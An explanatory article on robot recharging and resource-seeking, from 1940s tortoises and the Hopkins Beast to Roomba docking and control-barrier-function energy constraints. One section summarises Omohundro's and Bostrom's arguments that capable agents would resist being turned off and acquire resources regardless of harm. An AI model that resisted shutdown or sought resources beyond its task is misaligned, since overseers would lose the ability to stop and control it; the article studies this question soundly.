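# How engineers limit self-maintenance and resource-seeking in deployed robots

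## What robots need to keep running, and why the question arises

Self-maintenance is whatever keeps a robot able to work. Energy comes first, because a mobile robot's work drains its battery or fuel tank. The robot also has to stay within a range of temperatures, avoid damage and keep its sensors clean. It uses up consumables such as filters and cleaning fluid, and in time it needs repairs and spare parts. Resource-seeking is a wider term for behaviour that obtains things the robot does not yet have, such as a free charger, space to park or pass, computing time, or help from a person who can pull it out of a ditch. A trip to the charger counts as both. Robots that work for months at a time need both, and their engineers have to keep these needs from taking priority over the task or the people in charge.

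The state of charge is the energy left in a battery, as a percentage of what it can hold. The recharge threshold is the state of charge at which a robot stops accepting new work, or stops working, and goes to charge. The reserve is the energy a robot keeps so it can reach a charger or stop safely. Docking means driving onto a charging station and making electrical contact without human help. A fleet manager is software outside the robots that assigns tasks, routes and chargers to all of them when many share a site. The operator is the person or organisation with the right to command, stop or reassign the robot. An emergency stop is a control that halts the robot in a way its planning software cannot block.

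In *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier call an agent self-sufficient if it can sustain itself over extended periods. A robot that runs off a power cable does not qualify. Their main example is a robot that collects soda cans. It cannot collect while it charges, so cans pile up. If it charges for too long, the backlog becomes too large to clear even if the robot spends all its time away from the charger collecting. Pfeifer and Scheier call this an irrecoverable deficit, and they also define self-sufficiency as the ability to avoid such deficits. By this second definition, a robot can fail by spending too much time on its own upkeep as well as by running out of power.

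The can collector builds on an older thought experiment. In 1961 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a "Fungus Eater", a robot that collects uranium ore on a distant planet and feeds on a local fungus. Everything it does, including thinking, uses up fungus, and it dies if its store runs out, but its reward depends on the ore. Pfeifer and Scheier add that self-sufficiency makes an agent more autonomous, because it no longer depends on another agent for its energy. Nobody has to change the batteries of such a robot, but its operator can no longer rely on a flat battery to stop it if it strays.

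### Grey Walter's tortoises

Robots that look for their own electricity are nearly as old as electronic robots. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small three-wheeled machines, Elmer and Elsie, at home in about 1948 and was showing them to the press by December 1949. Six more followed in 1951. He called them tortoises. *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to his book *The Living Brain* (1953), lists a tortoise's working parts as two receptors (a photoelectric cell and a touch switch attached to the shell), two "nerve cells" (amplifying valves, each with a relay) and two effectors (a driving motor and a steering motor).

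The photocell turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the tortoise was heading. In the dark, the steering motor ran continuously and the tortoise wandered in loops. A moderate light closed one relay, which cut the steering motor and put the driving motor on full power, so the tortoise ran towards the light. A bright light also opened the other relay, which turned the steering motor back on at half speed, and the tortoise swerved away.

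Charging depended on the circuit's amplifiers losing gain as the batteries ran down, as Owen Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003). Walter fitted a hutch with a 20-watt lamp and an automatic charger. The lamp was bright enough to repel a tortoise with a fresh battery. When the battery was low, the lamp no longer triggered the swerve, so the tortoise continued into the hutch, where the charging system disabled its movement until the battery was full. The lamp then repelled it again and it left. Nothing in the steering circuit measured the battery level or compared it with a threshold.

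Holland judged the recharging scheme satisfactory in principle but found no record that the whole cycle ever ran with complete success. Long-exposure photographs show Elsie's path into the lit hutch, which confirms that light attracted the robot but not that a low battery played any part. In a 1950 BBC newsreel, Elsie heads straight for the hutch while the commentator explains that it runs home when its batteries begin to fail. Holland concluded that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight path. Walter admitted that most of the machines, left alone, "would perish by the wayside", out of energy after searching for light or struggling with obstacles and each other. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never got a charger.

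According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a technical history on David Buckley's website, neither a restored tortoise nor the modern replicas have shown the low-battery effect, though it suggests that finer adjustment of the relays and the right background light might produce it. The page also reprints a rival explanation from 1951, in which K. H. Fletcher suggested that a weak battery may have been unable to turn the steering motor, so the tortoise could not veer off. On either account, the "hunger" is a circuit responding differently when its power supply weakens. The tortoises are therefore poor evidence that a very simple machine ever kept itself running this way, although they are good evidence that one can home in on a charging hutch.

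### The Johns Hopkins automaton

A machine at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland is much better documented. *The Mobile Automaton*, the laboratory's short account from 1962, names two "survival mechanisms" that the design had to provide, one for replenishing energy and one for coping with obstacles. The builders chose the wall sockets already in the halls as the energy source.

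The automaton felt its way along the wall with a retractable arm. Two small switches on the arm kept contact with the wall, and two more sensed the outline of a socket's cover plate. Once the battery charge fell to a level the builders had set in advance, now called a recharge threshold, the automaton stopped at the next socket it met and pushed in two prongs. If current flowed, it stayed until its ammeter showed a sufficient charge, then withdrew the prongs and moved on. If the socket was dead, the automaton withdrew the prongs at once and looked for another. Other sensors turned it back from obstacles and the tops of stairs.

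All of this ran through a logic network with 17 Boolean (on-or-off) inputs and six Boolean outputs, which determined everything the automaton did. With this equipment it once ran on its own for 21 hours, circling through two halls and two connecting corridors and recharging about 25 times from four outlets. Engineers wired this behaviour in, whereas researchers later trained or evolved it in other robots.

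Reporters wrote about a larger successor, Mod II or "the Beast", in 1964, and *Hopkins Beast Autonomous Robot Mod II (Pre-Vision)* reprints their articles. Elizabeth Hall wrote in *Science Newsletter* that the machine's only purpose was to survive. It had run for over 400 hours and spent more than three-quarters of that time plugged in. Pfeifer and Scheier's can collector probably couldn't do its job on that schedule, but Mod II had no such job. George Carlton, who supervised the group, compared its intelligence to an ant's. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *The Beast*, describes the robot as non-computerized.

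Engineers could send Mod II a "sleep" command, which it stored and carried out some hours later. A writer for *Mechanix Illustrated* who arrived on a Monday found that staff had interrupted a survival test the previous Friday, lifted the robot onto a cart while it was charging, and taken it to the workshop for the weekend. The developers treated people, even those who got in its way on purpose, as part of its environment, like the furniture and the lifts. Mod II was built for survival, but staff could unplug it whenever they liked. Its survival circuits dealt with sockets, stairs and obstacles, and none of its reported behaviours concerned being switched off.

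### Energy for the sake of the task

Unlike Mod II, most working robots have a job, and their owners want them to survive only as far as the job requires. In *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) treat this as the key difference between robots and animals, since the goal for a rational robot and its owner is to get the most reward from the work, however long the robot lasts. They describe recharging at a fixed threshold as a standard approach in both research and commercial machines, and show that for some tasks the best policy is never to recharge.

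Their argument compares two totals. Suppose that work loses value with delay, by a factor β (between 0 and 1) for each unit of time. Let T be the length of one full cycle of charging, travelling and working, and let R₀ be the value of the first spell of work. A robot that goes on recharging for ever earns R₀ + R₀βᵀ + R₀β²ᵀ + …, where each exponent is a power of β, and this sum comes to R₀/(1 − βᵀ). A robot that stays at the work site until it is flat earns R₀ plus a bonus R₊, the extra work it does with the energy that the trip to the charger would have cost. It should therefore let itself run flat whenever

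R₀ + R₊ ≥ R₀/(1 − βᵀ).

When β is close to 1, future cycles are worth a great deal and the robot should charge. In very urgent work, such as a rescue, future cycles are worth almost nothing, and the last few minutes on site may be worth more than charging. Charging is an instrumental goal here, meaning one sought only because it helps with another goal, so the robot drops it when it stops helping.

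Two writers on advanced AI have used the same kind of reasoning to argue for a much more general claim, convergent resource acquisition, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek resources because resources help with nearly all goals. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. He argued that it will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to get more space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and it will have no built-in concern for whom it hurts. Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that many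 intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He counted self-preservation and resource acquisition among these goals, but allowed that agents with no easy way to acquire resources may often find that doing so isn't worth the effort.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He pointed out that filing a tax return is useful for many human purposes, yet people would not normally say they have a drive to do it. The same caution applies to calling an automaton "hungry". The claim is about what an agent has reason to do, given its goal and abilities, and does not depend on the agent feeling any appetite.

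A robot that stops work to charge is a small instance of the pattern, since it seeks energy for the sake of its task. Even if such robots' need for energy does not grow, and they return to work after charging and stop when their operators tell them to, this is hard to count as evidence against Omohundro and Bostrom, as the Hopkins automaton shows. It left the socket once its ammeter showed enough charge, but its builders had put the ammeter there, and its six outputs gave it no way to work out what a second battery would be good for. Omohundro expected a capable system to treat barriers to its own improvement as problems to solve. The automaton could not treat its ammeter that way, so its moderation mostly reflects its builders' choices.

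A tendency said to appear "unless explicitly counteracted" is also hard to test for in robots whose engineers routinely counteract it. A defender of the claim could attribute any robot's good behavior to its thresholds and stop buttons. A more informative case would be a robot that could see a use for more energy, space or computing than it had, could find a way to get it, and had no specific rule against doing so, but still left it alone. Whether any deployed robot comes close to that depends on what restrains each one and how much of that restraint the engineers had to add.

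## How a single robot decides to stop work and charge

A home or yard robot measures its battery charge and compares the reading with a recharge threshold. When the charge reaches that threshold, the robot suspends its task, finds its dock, lines itself up, checks that current is flowing, charges to a set level and goes back to work. The Hopkins automaton did much of this in 1962 with wall sockets and an ammeter. The main additions since then are a memory of the unfinished task and a charging station that guides the robot in.

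### Measuring the charge and leaving the task

iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, holds a patent that sets out the whole cycle. The patent office granted this version in 2018, but the description goes back to an application from January 2004. Cohen, Ozick and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods*, cover many optional designs, and no particular Roomba has to use them all. Their account is therefore better evidence of how engineers thought about the problem than of what any one model does.

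A robot can estimate how much energy it has left by adding up the current flowing into and out of the battery, or by reading the battery's voltage. It can also run a timer and check it against a stored table of how long the battery should last, or work for a fixed period and then charge without measuring anything. A timer is cheap, but it doesn't account for battery aging.

The estimate puts the robot in one of three energy bands. In the high band, it vacuums and keeps away from the base station, which sends out an infrared "avoidance" signal in all directions so that the robot does not knock it out of place. In the medium band, the robot still vacuums, but if it comes across one of the station's signals, it follows the signal in and docks. Cohen and colleagues call this passive seeking. In the low band, the robot stops vacuuming to save energy and actively searches for the station. It stops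 using movements such as spiralling, which are good for cleaning but poor for searching, and follows the walls instead.

Passive seeking disrupts the task very little, because the robot docks early only when cleaning has already brought it close to the station. It also reverses the robot's response to a single signal as the battery drains, as Grey Walter wanted in his tortoises. In iRobot's design, though, a program compares a measurement with a stored number that an engineer can change.

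The settings that makers publish are usually simpler. Yarbo lets owners of its yard robot, which can clear snow, choose a battery threshold for recharging between 15% and 30%. The robot also turns off its auger, the rotating screw that gathers the snow, at a level owners can set between 10% and 15%. The S1 Pro, a vacuuming and mopping robot, returns to its base at 10%, according to eufy's *What should I do if my S1 Pro returns to the base*. Smartmi's *Under what circumstances will the robot recharge/self-clean?* gives 15% for its robot.

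A robot that maps its surroundings can record where it stopped, and the S1 Pro returns to that spot if the owner has turned on the resume function. In the iRobot patent's basic room-cleaning pattern, the robot has no such spot to record because it drives straight until it meets an obstacle, then picks a new direction, often at random. The patent's claims also cover a robot that tracks its route and monitors how much of the room remains to be cleaned.

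### Finding the dock and making contact

Before a robot could dock by itself, someone often had to wheel a charger out to it. *Recharge docking system for mobile robot*, a 1986 patent application, describes that practice and an alternative in which the robot homed in on a beacon. The beacon worked only if it was in sight when the robot needed to charge. The application's own patrol robot had a map of points and paths, so it could work out the shortest way back from anywhere on its route. The operator received a warning at a charge level somewhat above the one at which the robot headed home. At the base, the charging unit extended an arm to touch a contact on the robot, and the robot returned to its patrol after charging.

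A household robot without a map has to rely on signals to find its charging station. In iRobot's design, the front of the station sends out two infrared beams with different codes, which Cohen and colleagues call red and green for convenience. The robot steers to keep the red beam on its right and the green beam on its left, which brings it to the narrow strip where they overlap. It then follows the strip straight to the charging contacts, slowing down as it approaches. The robot has to be within range of the signals for this to work, so iRobot asks owners in *Tips on Where and How you should place your Roomba® Home Base®* to put the station in an open, uncluttered area.

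Developers can also use ready-made docking software. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, first drives the robot to a "staging pose", a position and heading a short way from the dock. It then detects the dock and corrects its estimate of the dock's position as the robot approaches. In the worked example from Nav2's *Using Docking Server*, the staging pose is 70 cm from the dock, the robot moves at 15 cm per second, and it counts as docked once it is within 5 cm of the target. Nav2's developers report that this robot docked every time in a repeated demonstration, even when they moved the dock between and during runs. The test began with the dock in view, so it provides little evidence about whether a robot on the far side of a cluttered building could get close enough to see the dock.

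iRobot's robot and charging station each check the connection before the battery starts charging. While the station is empty, its contacts carry only 5 volts and at most a thousandth of an amp, which is harmless to a person or a pet. The robot's contacts have a known electrical resistance, so when they touch the station, the voltage drops into a range that the station's microprocessor recognises. The station supplies the charging current, up to about 22 volts and 1.25 amps, only after it detects this drop. The robot detects the higher voltage, turns off its drive motors and lets current into the battery. The robot's processor must keep sending pulses along a control line during charging, so charging stops if the processor freezes.

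Nav2 can make a similar check by reading the current from the robot's battery monitor. By default, it treats the attempt as a failure if charging doesn't start within five seconds.

### How far to charge before going back

Most of these robots resume unfinished work before their batteries are full. Yarbo lets owners set the resume level between 50% and 80%. The S1 Pro goes back to work at 65%, and Xiaomi's S40 Pro vacuum resumes once its battery passes 80%.

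All of these levels are far above the recharge threshold, because a robot that left its dock just above the threshold could spend more time travelling than working. Suppose a robot has a 60 watt-hour (Wh) battery, draws 20 watts whether it is driving or working, and heads back to charge at 15%. Its dock is 60 seconds away. If it left the dock at 16%, it could use 0.6 Wh before it reached the threshold again. The drive out would use 0.33 Wh of that, leaving enough for 48 seconds of work for every two minutes of travel. If it left at 65%, it could work for 89 minutes with the same two minutes of travel. Engineers call a deliberate gap between two switching points hysteresis, and a thermostat uses one to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

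Charging too much is also a problem, as it was for Pfeifer and Scheier's can collector. One solution is to charge only as much as the remaining work requires. iRobot's *Recharge and Resume* describes models that do this by using a saved map to work out what they still have to clean. The robots also have a maximum charging time, after which they go back to work anyway. For the older Roomba 900 series, iRobot gives a charging time of 90 minutes.

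Some owners dislike fixed resume levels. In *Recharging after low battery forces return to dock*, a Roborock forum question, an owner asked how to lower the level from about 80% to 40%, because one charge was nearly enough to clean the whole floor.

Even with enough charge to resume, a robot may have to stay on its dock. Xiaomi's vacuum does not resume by itself in Do Not Disturb mode, or if someone has moved it, reset it or steered it by hand during the charge. According to Husqvarna's *Automower® robotic lawn mower is not cutting according to the schedule*, the mower restarts only within its scheduled hours. Some vacuums also limit how many times they will recharge and resume a job. eufy tells RoboVac owners that the robot will not resume a third time. In *Large house cleaning*, a Roborock S5 owner described a robot that stopped after three rounds with parts of the house uncleaned. Both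 robots leave the job unfinished and stay on the dock until a person or a schedule starts them again.

### How much energy the trip home needs

The same made-up robot can be used to check whether a 15% threshold is reasonable. A 60-second trip at 20 watts takes 0.33 Wh, and five minutes of failed docking attempts take another 1.67 Wh, for a total of 2 Wh, or 3.3% of the battery. Five minutes is a fair allowance because Nav2's default limits give each attempt up to 5 seconds to detect the dock, 30 seconds to approach and 5 seconds to wait for current. A first attempt and three retries would take at most 160 seconds, plus the time to back away between them.

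A 15% threshold leaves 9 Wh, which is 7 Wh more than the robot needs to get home and make its docking attempts. With a new battery in a tidy room, most of that margin would go unused. But if the battery has aged and holds only 36 Wh, and its gauge reads five percentage points too high, then a reading of 15% means the battery has 10% left, or 3.6 Wh. The robot can still get home and make its docking attempts, but a blocked doorway that adds five minutes of driving uses up the remaining 1.6 Wh. By default, Nav2 allows a robot up to 1,000 seconds to reach the staging pose, which would use 5.6 Wh at 20 watts.

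A fixed threshold also ignores how far away the robot is. An alternative is to calculate the threshold from the distance:

threshold = (P × t + D + M) / C

Here P is the power the robot draws, t is the time it needs to get home, D is the energy reserved for docking attempts, M is a safety margin and C is the battery's capacity. With 1.67 Wh for docking and a margin of 3 Wh, the robot should leave at 8.3% when it is one minute from the dock and at 13.3% when it is ten minutes away. The fixed 15% threshold preserves this margin for trips of up to 13 minutes, but sends the robot home too late to preserve it on longer ones. When the robot is close to the dock, the fixed threshold makes it stop work 12 minutes earlier than necessary on each charge.

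Some owners complain that their robots return to charge too early. In *Return to dock threshold* (2025), the owner of a Tapo vacuum said that returning at 19% was far too early for a small home. According to the owner, the robot could have finished and returned using another 10% of its charge, but it split the job in two. In *Low batterie (bypass)*, a Yarbo owner asked for a way to keep the robot working when it reaches 20% with one minute of work left. Another owner suggested pausing the job and lowering the threshold to 15%, but the first had only realised what was happening on hearing the robot dock. A third wanted the robot to keep working if it predicted that it could finish and return with some charge to spare. Yarbo replied that it would pass the idea to its product team.

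These owners have a point, since one more minute of work would use 0.6% of the made-up robot's battery. But the threshold may also protect the battery. Someone else in the Yarbo discussion pointed out that this kind of battery should not go below 20% too often. In that case, a calculated threshold would also need a minimum.

To calculate the energy required to get home, a robot needs its own location and the routes that are open. A robot that is lost, or whose usual route is blocked, will miscalculate just when it most needs the reserve. A fixed battery threshold works without a map, and owners can predict what the robot will do, which may help explain why thresholds are so common. Some research controllers go further than either method by checking every movement command against the energy needed to get home.

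### When docking fails

A long trip home may cause trouble even if the battery lasts. In *Issues Docking when the Battery is Below 20%*, a Yarbo owner with a long driveway described a robot that left for its dock at 20% charge and arrived with less. It found the dock but took a long time to centre itself, shuffling back and forth on top of it. The owner raised the threshold to 22% and reported quicker docking over the next few storms. Another owner wondered whether the software switched to a different docking routine below 20%. Someone else blamed wet, muddy or icy docks, on which the robot's tracks slip. A few storms at one house aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially as snow could both drain the battery and coat the dock.

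When a robotic mower fails to reach its charging station, the problem is often the route. Husqvarna says its mowers show an "Empty battery" message when they don't have enough charge left to find the station. The cause may be the wrong search settings or a broken or badly placed guide wire, which the mower follows home. The manual for the wireless Automower 550 EPOS also lists obstacles and the loss of an accurate position as possible causes. An old battery can fail with less warning, and Husqvarna says one sign of ageing is that the mower stops on the lawn with an empty battery and no error message.

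Husqvarna also warns that stay-out zones, areas the owner has marked as off limits to the mower, can interfere with docking. This implies that the mower will not cross a zone even when its battery is low. If a zone blocks the only route to the charging station, the mower can run out of power before it gets there, and the owner has to move the zone.

When a docking attempt fails, Nav2 sends the robot back to the staging pose to try again, up to three times by default. If the last attempt fails, the docking software stops and returns an error code. The codes in Nav2's *DockRobot Action* indicate whether the robot failed to reach the staging pose, detect the dock, control its approach or start charging. The program that requested the docking must then handle the failure, and may try another listed dock or call a person.

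Consumer robots behave similarly. If the S1 Pro is trapped for more than six hours, it goes to sleep and ends the cleaning task. Once freed, it treats the task as complete and returns to charge. Narwal's *What to Do When Your Robot Vacuum Runs Out of Battery Mid-Cleaning* says that a vacuum with an empty battery will stop in place or try to return, depending on the model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a robot could sound an alarm when its charge becomes critical.

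Designers can accept a stranded vacuum or mower because it is easy to rescue and does little harm where it stops. Someone carries it back to the dock, and the cleaning or mowing is delayed by a few hours. To prevent every stranding, designers would have to make the robot keep a much larger reserve of charge, which would shorten every working trip, or let it do more to reach power, such as pushing harder against obstacles or crossing a stay-out zone. Either would usually be worse than having to carry the robot back occasionally. This reasoning depends on the machine being safe when it stops, which may not be true of a car in a traffic lane.

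### What the charging cycle leaves out

When iRobot's vacuum "actively searches" for energy, it is searching for its own base station. It cannot use wall sockets, because it has no plug and its program does not represent them. Another docking patent application, *Autonomous machine for docking with a docking station and method for docking* (2005), likewise has the robot return to a station at a known location before its battery runs out. Nav2 can store many docks, and its worked example has a home dock and two shared fallback docks. The docking software does not search for new docks, so either a person enters their positions in advance or a program supplies the position and type of a dock that is not on the list.

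A household robot whose only dock has lost power can try that dock again, wait or stop, whereas the Hopkins automaton could move on from a dead socket to another one.

Battery capacity also limits how much energy a robot takes. In iRobot's design, once the battery is full and the job is done, the robot stands by on its dock until something starts the next cleaning cycle, perhaps drawing a trickle of current to stay charged. If eufy's S1 Pro returns to its dock with more than 10% of its charge and the cleaning unfinished, and none of the listed reasons applies (an empty water tank, for example), the company treats the return as a possible fault and asks the owner to send in the robot's map and activity log.

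Engineers had to add some of these limits on purpose, including the maximum charging time, the cap on how often a robot may resume work, and the rule that keeps a mower out of a flower bed on its way to the charger. Other limits exist because the robot lacks the ability to do something. For example, a Roomba needs no rule against unplugging a lamp to use the socket because it has no way to unplug one.

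## Energy as a constraint on the robot's commands

With a fixed recharge threshold, the robot carries out its task normally until the battery falls to a set level, then suspends the task completely. Control engineers have developed a more gradual method. Many times a minute, software checks whether the task's next command would leave the robot too little energy to get home, and changes the command only if it would. In its basic form, the method limits how the robot may pursue its existing goal, without adding a goal of obtaining energy.

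### The closest permitted command

The method works with any task that produces a stream of commands, such as velocities for a wheeled robot. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, call the task's command û. At each moment, the robot carries out the command u that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to E_min ≤ E ≤ E_chg

Here E is the energy in the battery, E_min is the lowest level allowed, and E_chg is the level that counts as fully charged. The expression ‖u − û‖ measures how far apart the two commands are. The robot carries out û if it is permitted, and otherwise carries out the permitted command closest to it.

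The limits apply to the battery's energy, E, but the software sets the robot's velocity, u. A control barrier function converts a limit on E into a limit on u.

### What a control barrier function does

Let h be a number calculated from the robot's state, here its position and charge. Engineers choose h so that it is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set. In the definition that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give, h is a control barrier function if the robot always has at least one available command that satisfies

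dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The full definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.)

The function h works as a safety margin. The condition lets the margin shrink, but no faster than α times its current size. This limit falls as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore stays there.

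### A robot on a line

Suppose a robot works along a straight corridor with its charger at position 0. Its battery drains at p = 0.05 percentage points per second, its top speed is v = 0.5 metres per second, and its engineers want it to keep a reserve of 10%. From x metres away, the trip home at top speed uses (p/v)x points of charge, or 0.1 points per metre. The margin is what remains after subtracting the reserve and the trip home:

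h = E − 10 − (p/v)x

If u is the robot's outward speed, h changes at a rate of −p − (p/v)u, because the battery drains while the trip home gets longer. Putting this into the barrier condition and rearranging gives

u ≤ v(αh/p − 1).

Suppose α is 0.01 per second and the robot is 50 metres from home. The trip back needs 5 points of charge, so h = E − 15. At 25% charge, the robot may move outward at up to 0.5 metres per second, which is its top speed, so the constraint has no effect. At 20%, the limit is zero, so the robot may go no further. At 15%, the limit is −0.5 metres per second, so the robot must return at full speed.

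Between these levels, the robot gives up only part of the task. At 22% charge, for example, it can move away from the charger at up to 0.2 metres per second. If the task commands 0.3, the robot moves at 0.2. If the task commands 0.1, or a move towards the charger, the robot follows the command unchanged.

Suppose the robot is 50 metres from the charger with 20% charge, and its task commands keep directing it outward. The robot stops, then backs towards the charger, slowly at first and then faster. It arrives after about 184 seconds with 10.8% charge. With a fixed threshold of 20%, it would have turned around at once and arrived after 100 seconds with 15%.

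Whether the extra 84 seconds are useful depends on the task. A robot with a camera may still see something worthwhile as it backs away, but one that has to stay at the 50-metre mark gains nothing. A larger α would suit the second robot better. With α = 0.05, it could stay at 50 metres until its charge fell to 16%, but would then have to leave much more sharply.

Ames and colleagues explain that some earlier barrier methods never let h fall, which they consider stricter than necessary. In the corridor, that rule would give u ≤ −0.5 at every level of charge, so the robot would have to drive home at full speed even with a full battery.

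### The upper limit on energy

Notomista and Egerstedt combine both energy limits in one function, (E_chg − E)(E − E_min), which is positive only when the charge E is between the two limits. In their battery model, a command affects the charge only indirectly, by moving the robot into or out of a place where it can charge. They therefore apply the barrier idea twice, first to the energy function and then to a second function that includes its rate of change.

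Once the battery reaches the upper limit, E_chg, the robot may not carry out commands that would charge it further, even if the extra energy would help with the task. Ames and colleagues include a similar limit to prevent overcharging. The limit covers only the energy in the robot's own battery. It would not stop a robot from collecting spare battery packs if it had some way to do so, and little can be inferred from it about a more general agent that could look for ways around it.

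A robot that followed only these two limits could leave the charger after a brief top-up and soon have to come back. To prevent this, Notomista and Egerstedt add a separate term that draws the charge towards E_chg. Its weight is high while the robot is charging and low while it is working. When they removed this term in a simulation, the robot visited chargers more often and deviated more from its task overall, because making the smallest change at each moment does not necessarily minimize the total change over a day. This term is the closest their method comes to giving the robot a goal of getting energy, and that goal is met once the battery is full.

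Other researchers plan the return trip explicitly. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a program called eware, which generates candidate flight paths that follow the mission for a while and then return to the charging station. The program lets the mission continue only if the robot has enough energy.

### Tests on the Robotarium

The Robotarium is a testbed of small wheeled robots that researchers can use remotely. In a test that Ames and colleagues report, six of its robots had to spread out and monitor a rectangular area for much longer than one battery charge would last. There were six charging stations, and two more robots moved around as obstacles. As in the corridor example, the energy margin was a robot's charge minus a minimum and minus the energy needed to reach a station. The controller treated the energy and collision limits as hard constraints and the monitoring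 task as a soft one, which it could relax at a penalty. The robots avoided the obstacles and left to recharge while the team went on covering the area.

The researchers simulated the batteries in this test and projected the charging stations onto the floor. The test is good evidence that the controller can direct real robots in real time, but little evidence of how well the method works with real batteries.

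Notomista and Egerstedt's own Robotarium test is better evidence on that point. Seven robots covered an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres and recharged at wireless stations, and their measured battery levels stayed between the two limits. The drain model was deliberately pessimistic and assumed that the motors always drew their maximum power. The robots covered the area less well when some of them had to charge.

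### Getting home through unknown surroundings

In a building, the straight-line distance to the charger can be much shorter than the trip. Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, therefore use the length of an actual route. The robot builds a map as it explores, and a path planner finds a route to the charger through the mapped area. The controller tracks an imaginary point on this route, which starts at the robot's position. When the energy margin runs low, the controller slides the point towards the charger, and a second constraint keeps the robot close to the point. If a new route would break the energy limit, the software keeps the old one and extends it to the robot's current position.

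Fouad and colleagues compared this method with fixed thresholds in three simulated mazes, with 50 runs for each case. The robot had an energy budget of 12 kilojoules, and under the fixed thresholds it turned for home with 30%, 50% or 60% of that budget left. At a return speed of 0.5 metres per second, the robot covered 5% more area with the barrier method than with the 50% threshold and 20% more than with the 60% threshold, although it never overran the budget with either threshold. With the 30% threshold, it covered more area than with the barrier method but overran the budget in many runs.

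At 0.1 metres per second, the robot with the 30% threshold covered a median of 268 square metres, compared with 204 for the barrier method, but the fixed-threshold robots exceeded their budget in most runs at this speed. A well-chosen threshold can be safe, but the right choice depends on the building and the robot's speed, both of which the barrier method adjusts for.

The hardware test used one wheeled rover, an AgileX Scout Mini, which mapped corridors on a budget of 7 kilojoules. The researchers estimated its energy use from voltage and current readings and simulated a battery swap at the charging spot. The rover had used its whole budget by the time it got back. That is efficient, but it leaves no energy to deal with a blocked dock or a failed docking attempt, so engineers would have to reserve some energy before setting the budget.

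More recent work adds danger zones and allows for errors in the robots' measured positions and movements. Niu, Nasif and Notomista (2026), in *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control*, tested a controller on four real robots with simulated batteries. When one robot ran low, two others were in its way. The engineers had ranked energy above the task, so the controller moved the two robots aside, even though this briefly made the team worse at its task. The low robot reached the charger before its charge fell below the minimum. In 100 simulations with ten robots, no robot fell below the minimum charge of 10%.

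### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the drain model is correct or overestimates the drain. Suppose the corridor robot's battery drains at 0.06 points per second instead of the modelled 0.05. If the robot starts home from 50 metres with 15% charge, it arrives with 9%, which is below its reserve. If it has 20% at 50 metres and retreats gradually, it still arrives with about 10.2%, because the controller keeps reading the battery and speeds up the return.

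Ames and colleagues point out that the barrier condition also pushes a system back towards the safe set if noise or a modelling error forces it out. The corridor robot cannot benefit from this because at top speed it can only keep h constant, so it cannot recover lost margin before it reaches the charger.

Speeding up can also make matters worse, because a faster robot draws more power. Fouad and colleagues show that if the actual power drain exceeds their model's estimate by more than a certain amount, no steady return speed satisfies the equations and the robot's speed becomes unstable. Planning for a slower return allows for a larger error in the estimate.

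Robots must also move as the model predicts. According to *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019), the Robotarium had run thousands of experiments with barrier functions, but wheel slip and lost data packets still kept it from operating without human supervision. The paper proposes barrier functions that account for these disturbances.

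The constraint keeps the robot charged only if the charger works and the robot can reach it. The corridor robot's h includes the charger's position but not whether the charger has power. The robot could satisfy the condition throughout the trip and arrive with 10% charge at a dead charger. It would not try another charger unless an engineer had added a rule for that, and the reserve would have to cover the extra distance. A door that closes during the mission can also cut the robot off from the charger. Fouad and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume that obstacles do not move.

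### When the constraints conflict

When the corridor robot is 50 metres away with 15% charge, the energy constraint requires it to return at full speed. If a person is standing in its path, a collision constraint prevents it from moving that way. No command satisfies both constraints, so the optimisation problem has no solution and the software needs a fallback.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that two constraints may be impossible to satisfy together even when each can be satisfied alone. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which a set of upper and lower limits can always be satisfied together. That result assumes that commands can be any size, but real robots have limited speed and acceleration.

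Two limits on a robot's commands can come into conflict within a single control step. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a drone flying at about 20 metres per second that had to stay within 500 metres of two fixed points. The standard controller had a valid command, but carrying it out would have put the drone, half a second later, in a state where it could obey either limit but not both. Yang and He's controller checks one step ahead and changes the command while valid options remain. In all 20 paired simulations of a demanding task with four drones, the standard controller ran out of valid commands and theirs completed the task. These limits concerned distance, but a drone would have to meet an energy limit with the same limited acceleration.

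Energy constraints have also conflicted with other limits on real machines. Niu and colleagues warn that their controller may have no valid command if several robots near a danger zone need to charge at once. In *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs* (Niu and Notomista, 2026), four real quadcopters fought a simulated fire in a small cage, each calculating its own commands. About 85 seconds into the test, one drone tried to reach the charger, but collision avoidance held it back because two others were in the way. This caused the test's only violation of the energy limit. The feasibility argument covered the energy limit and the no-fly zone around the fire, but not collisions between drones.

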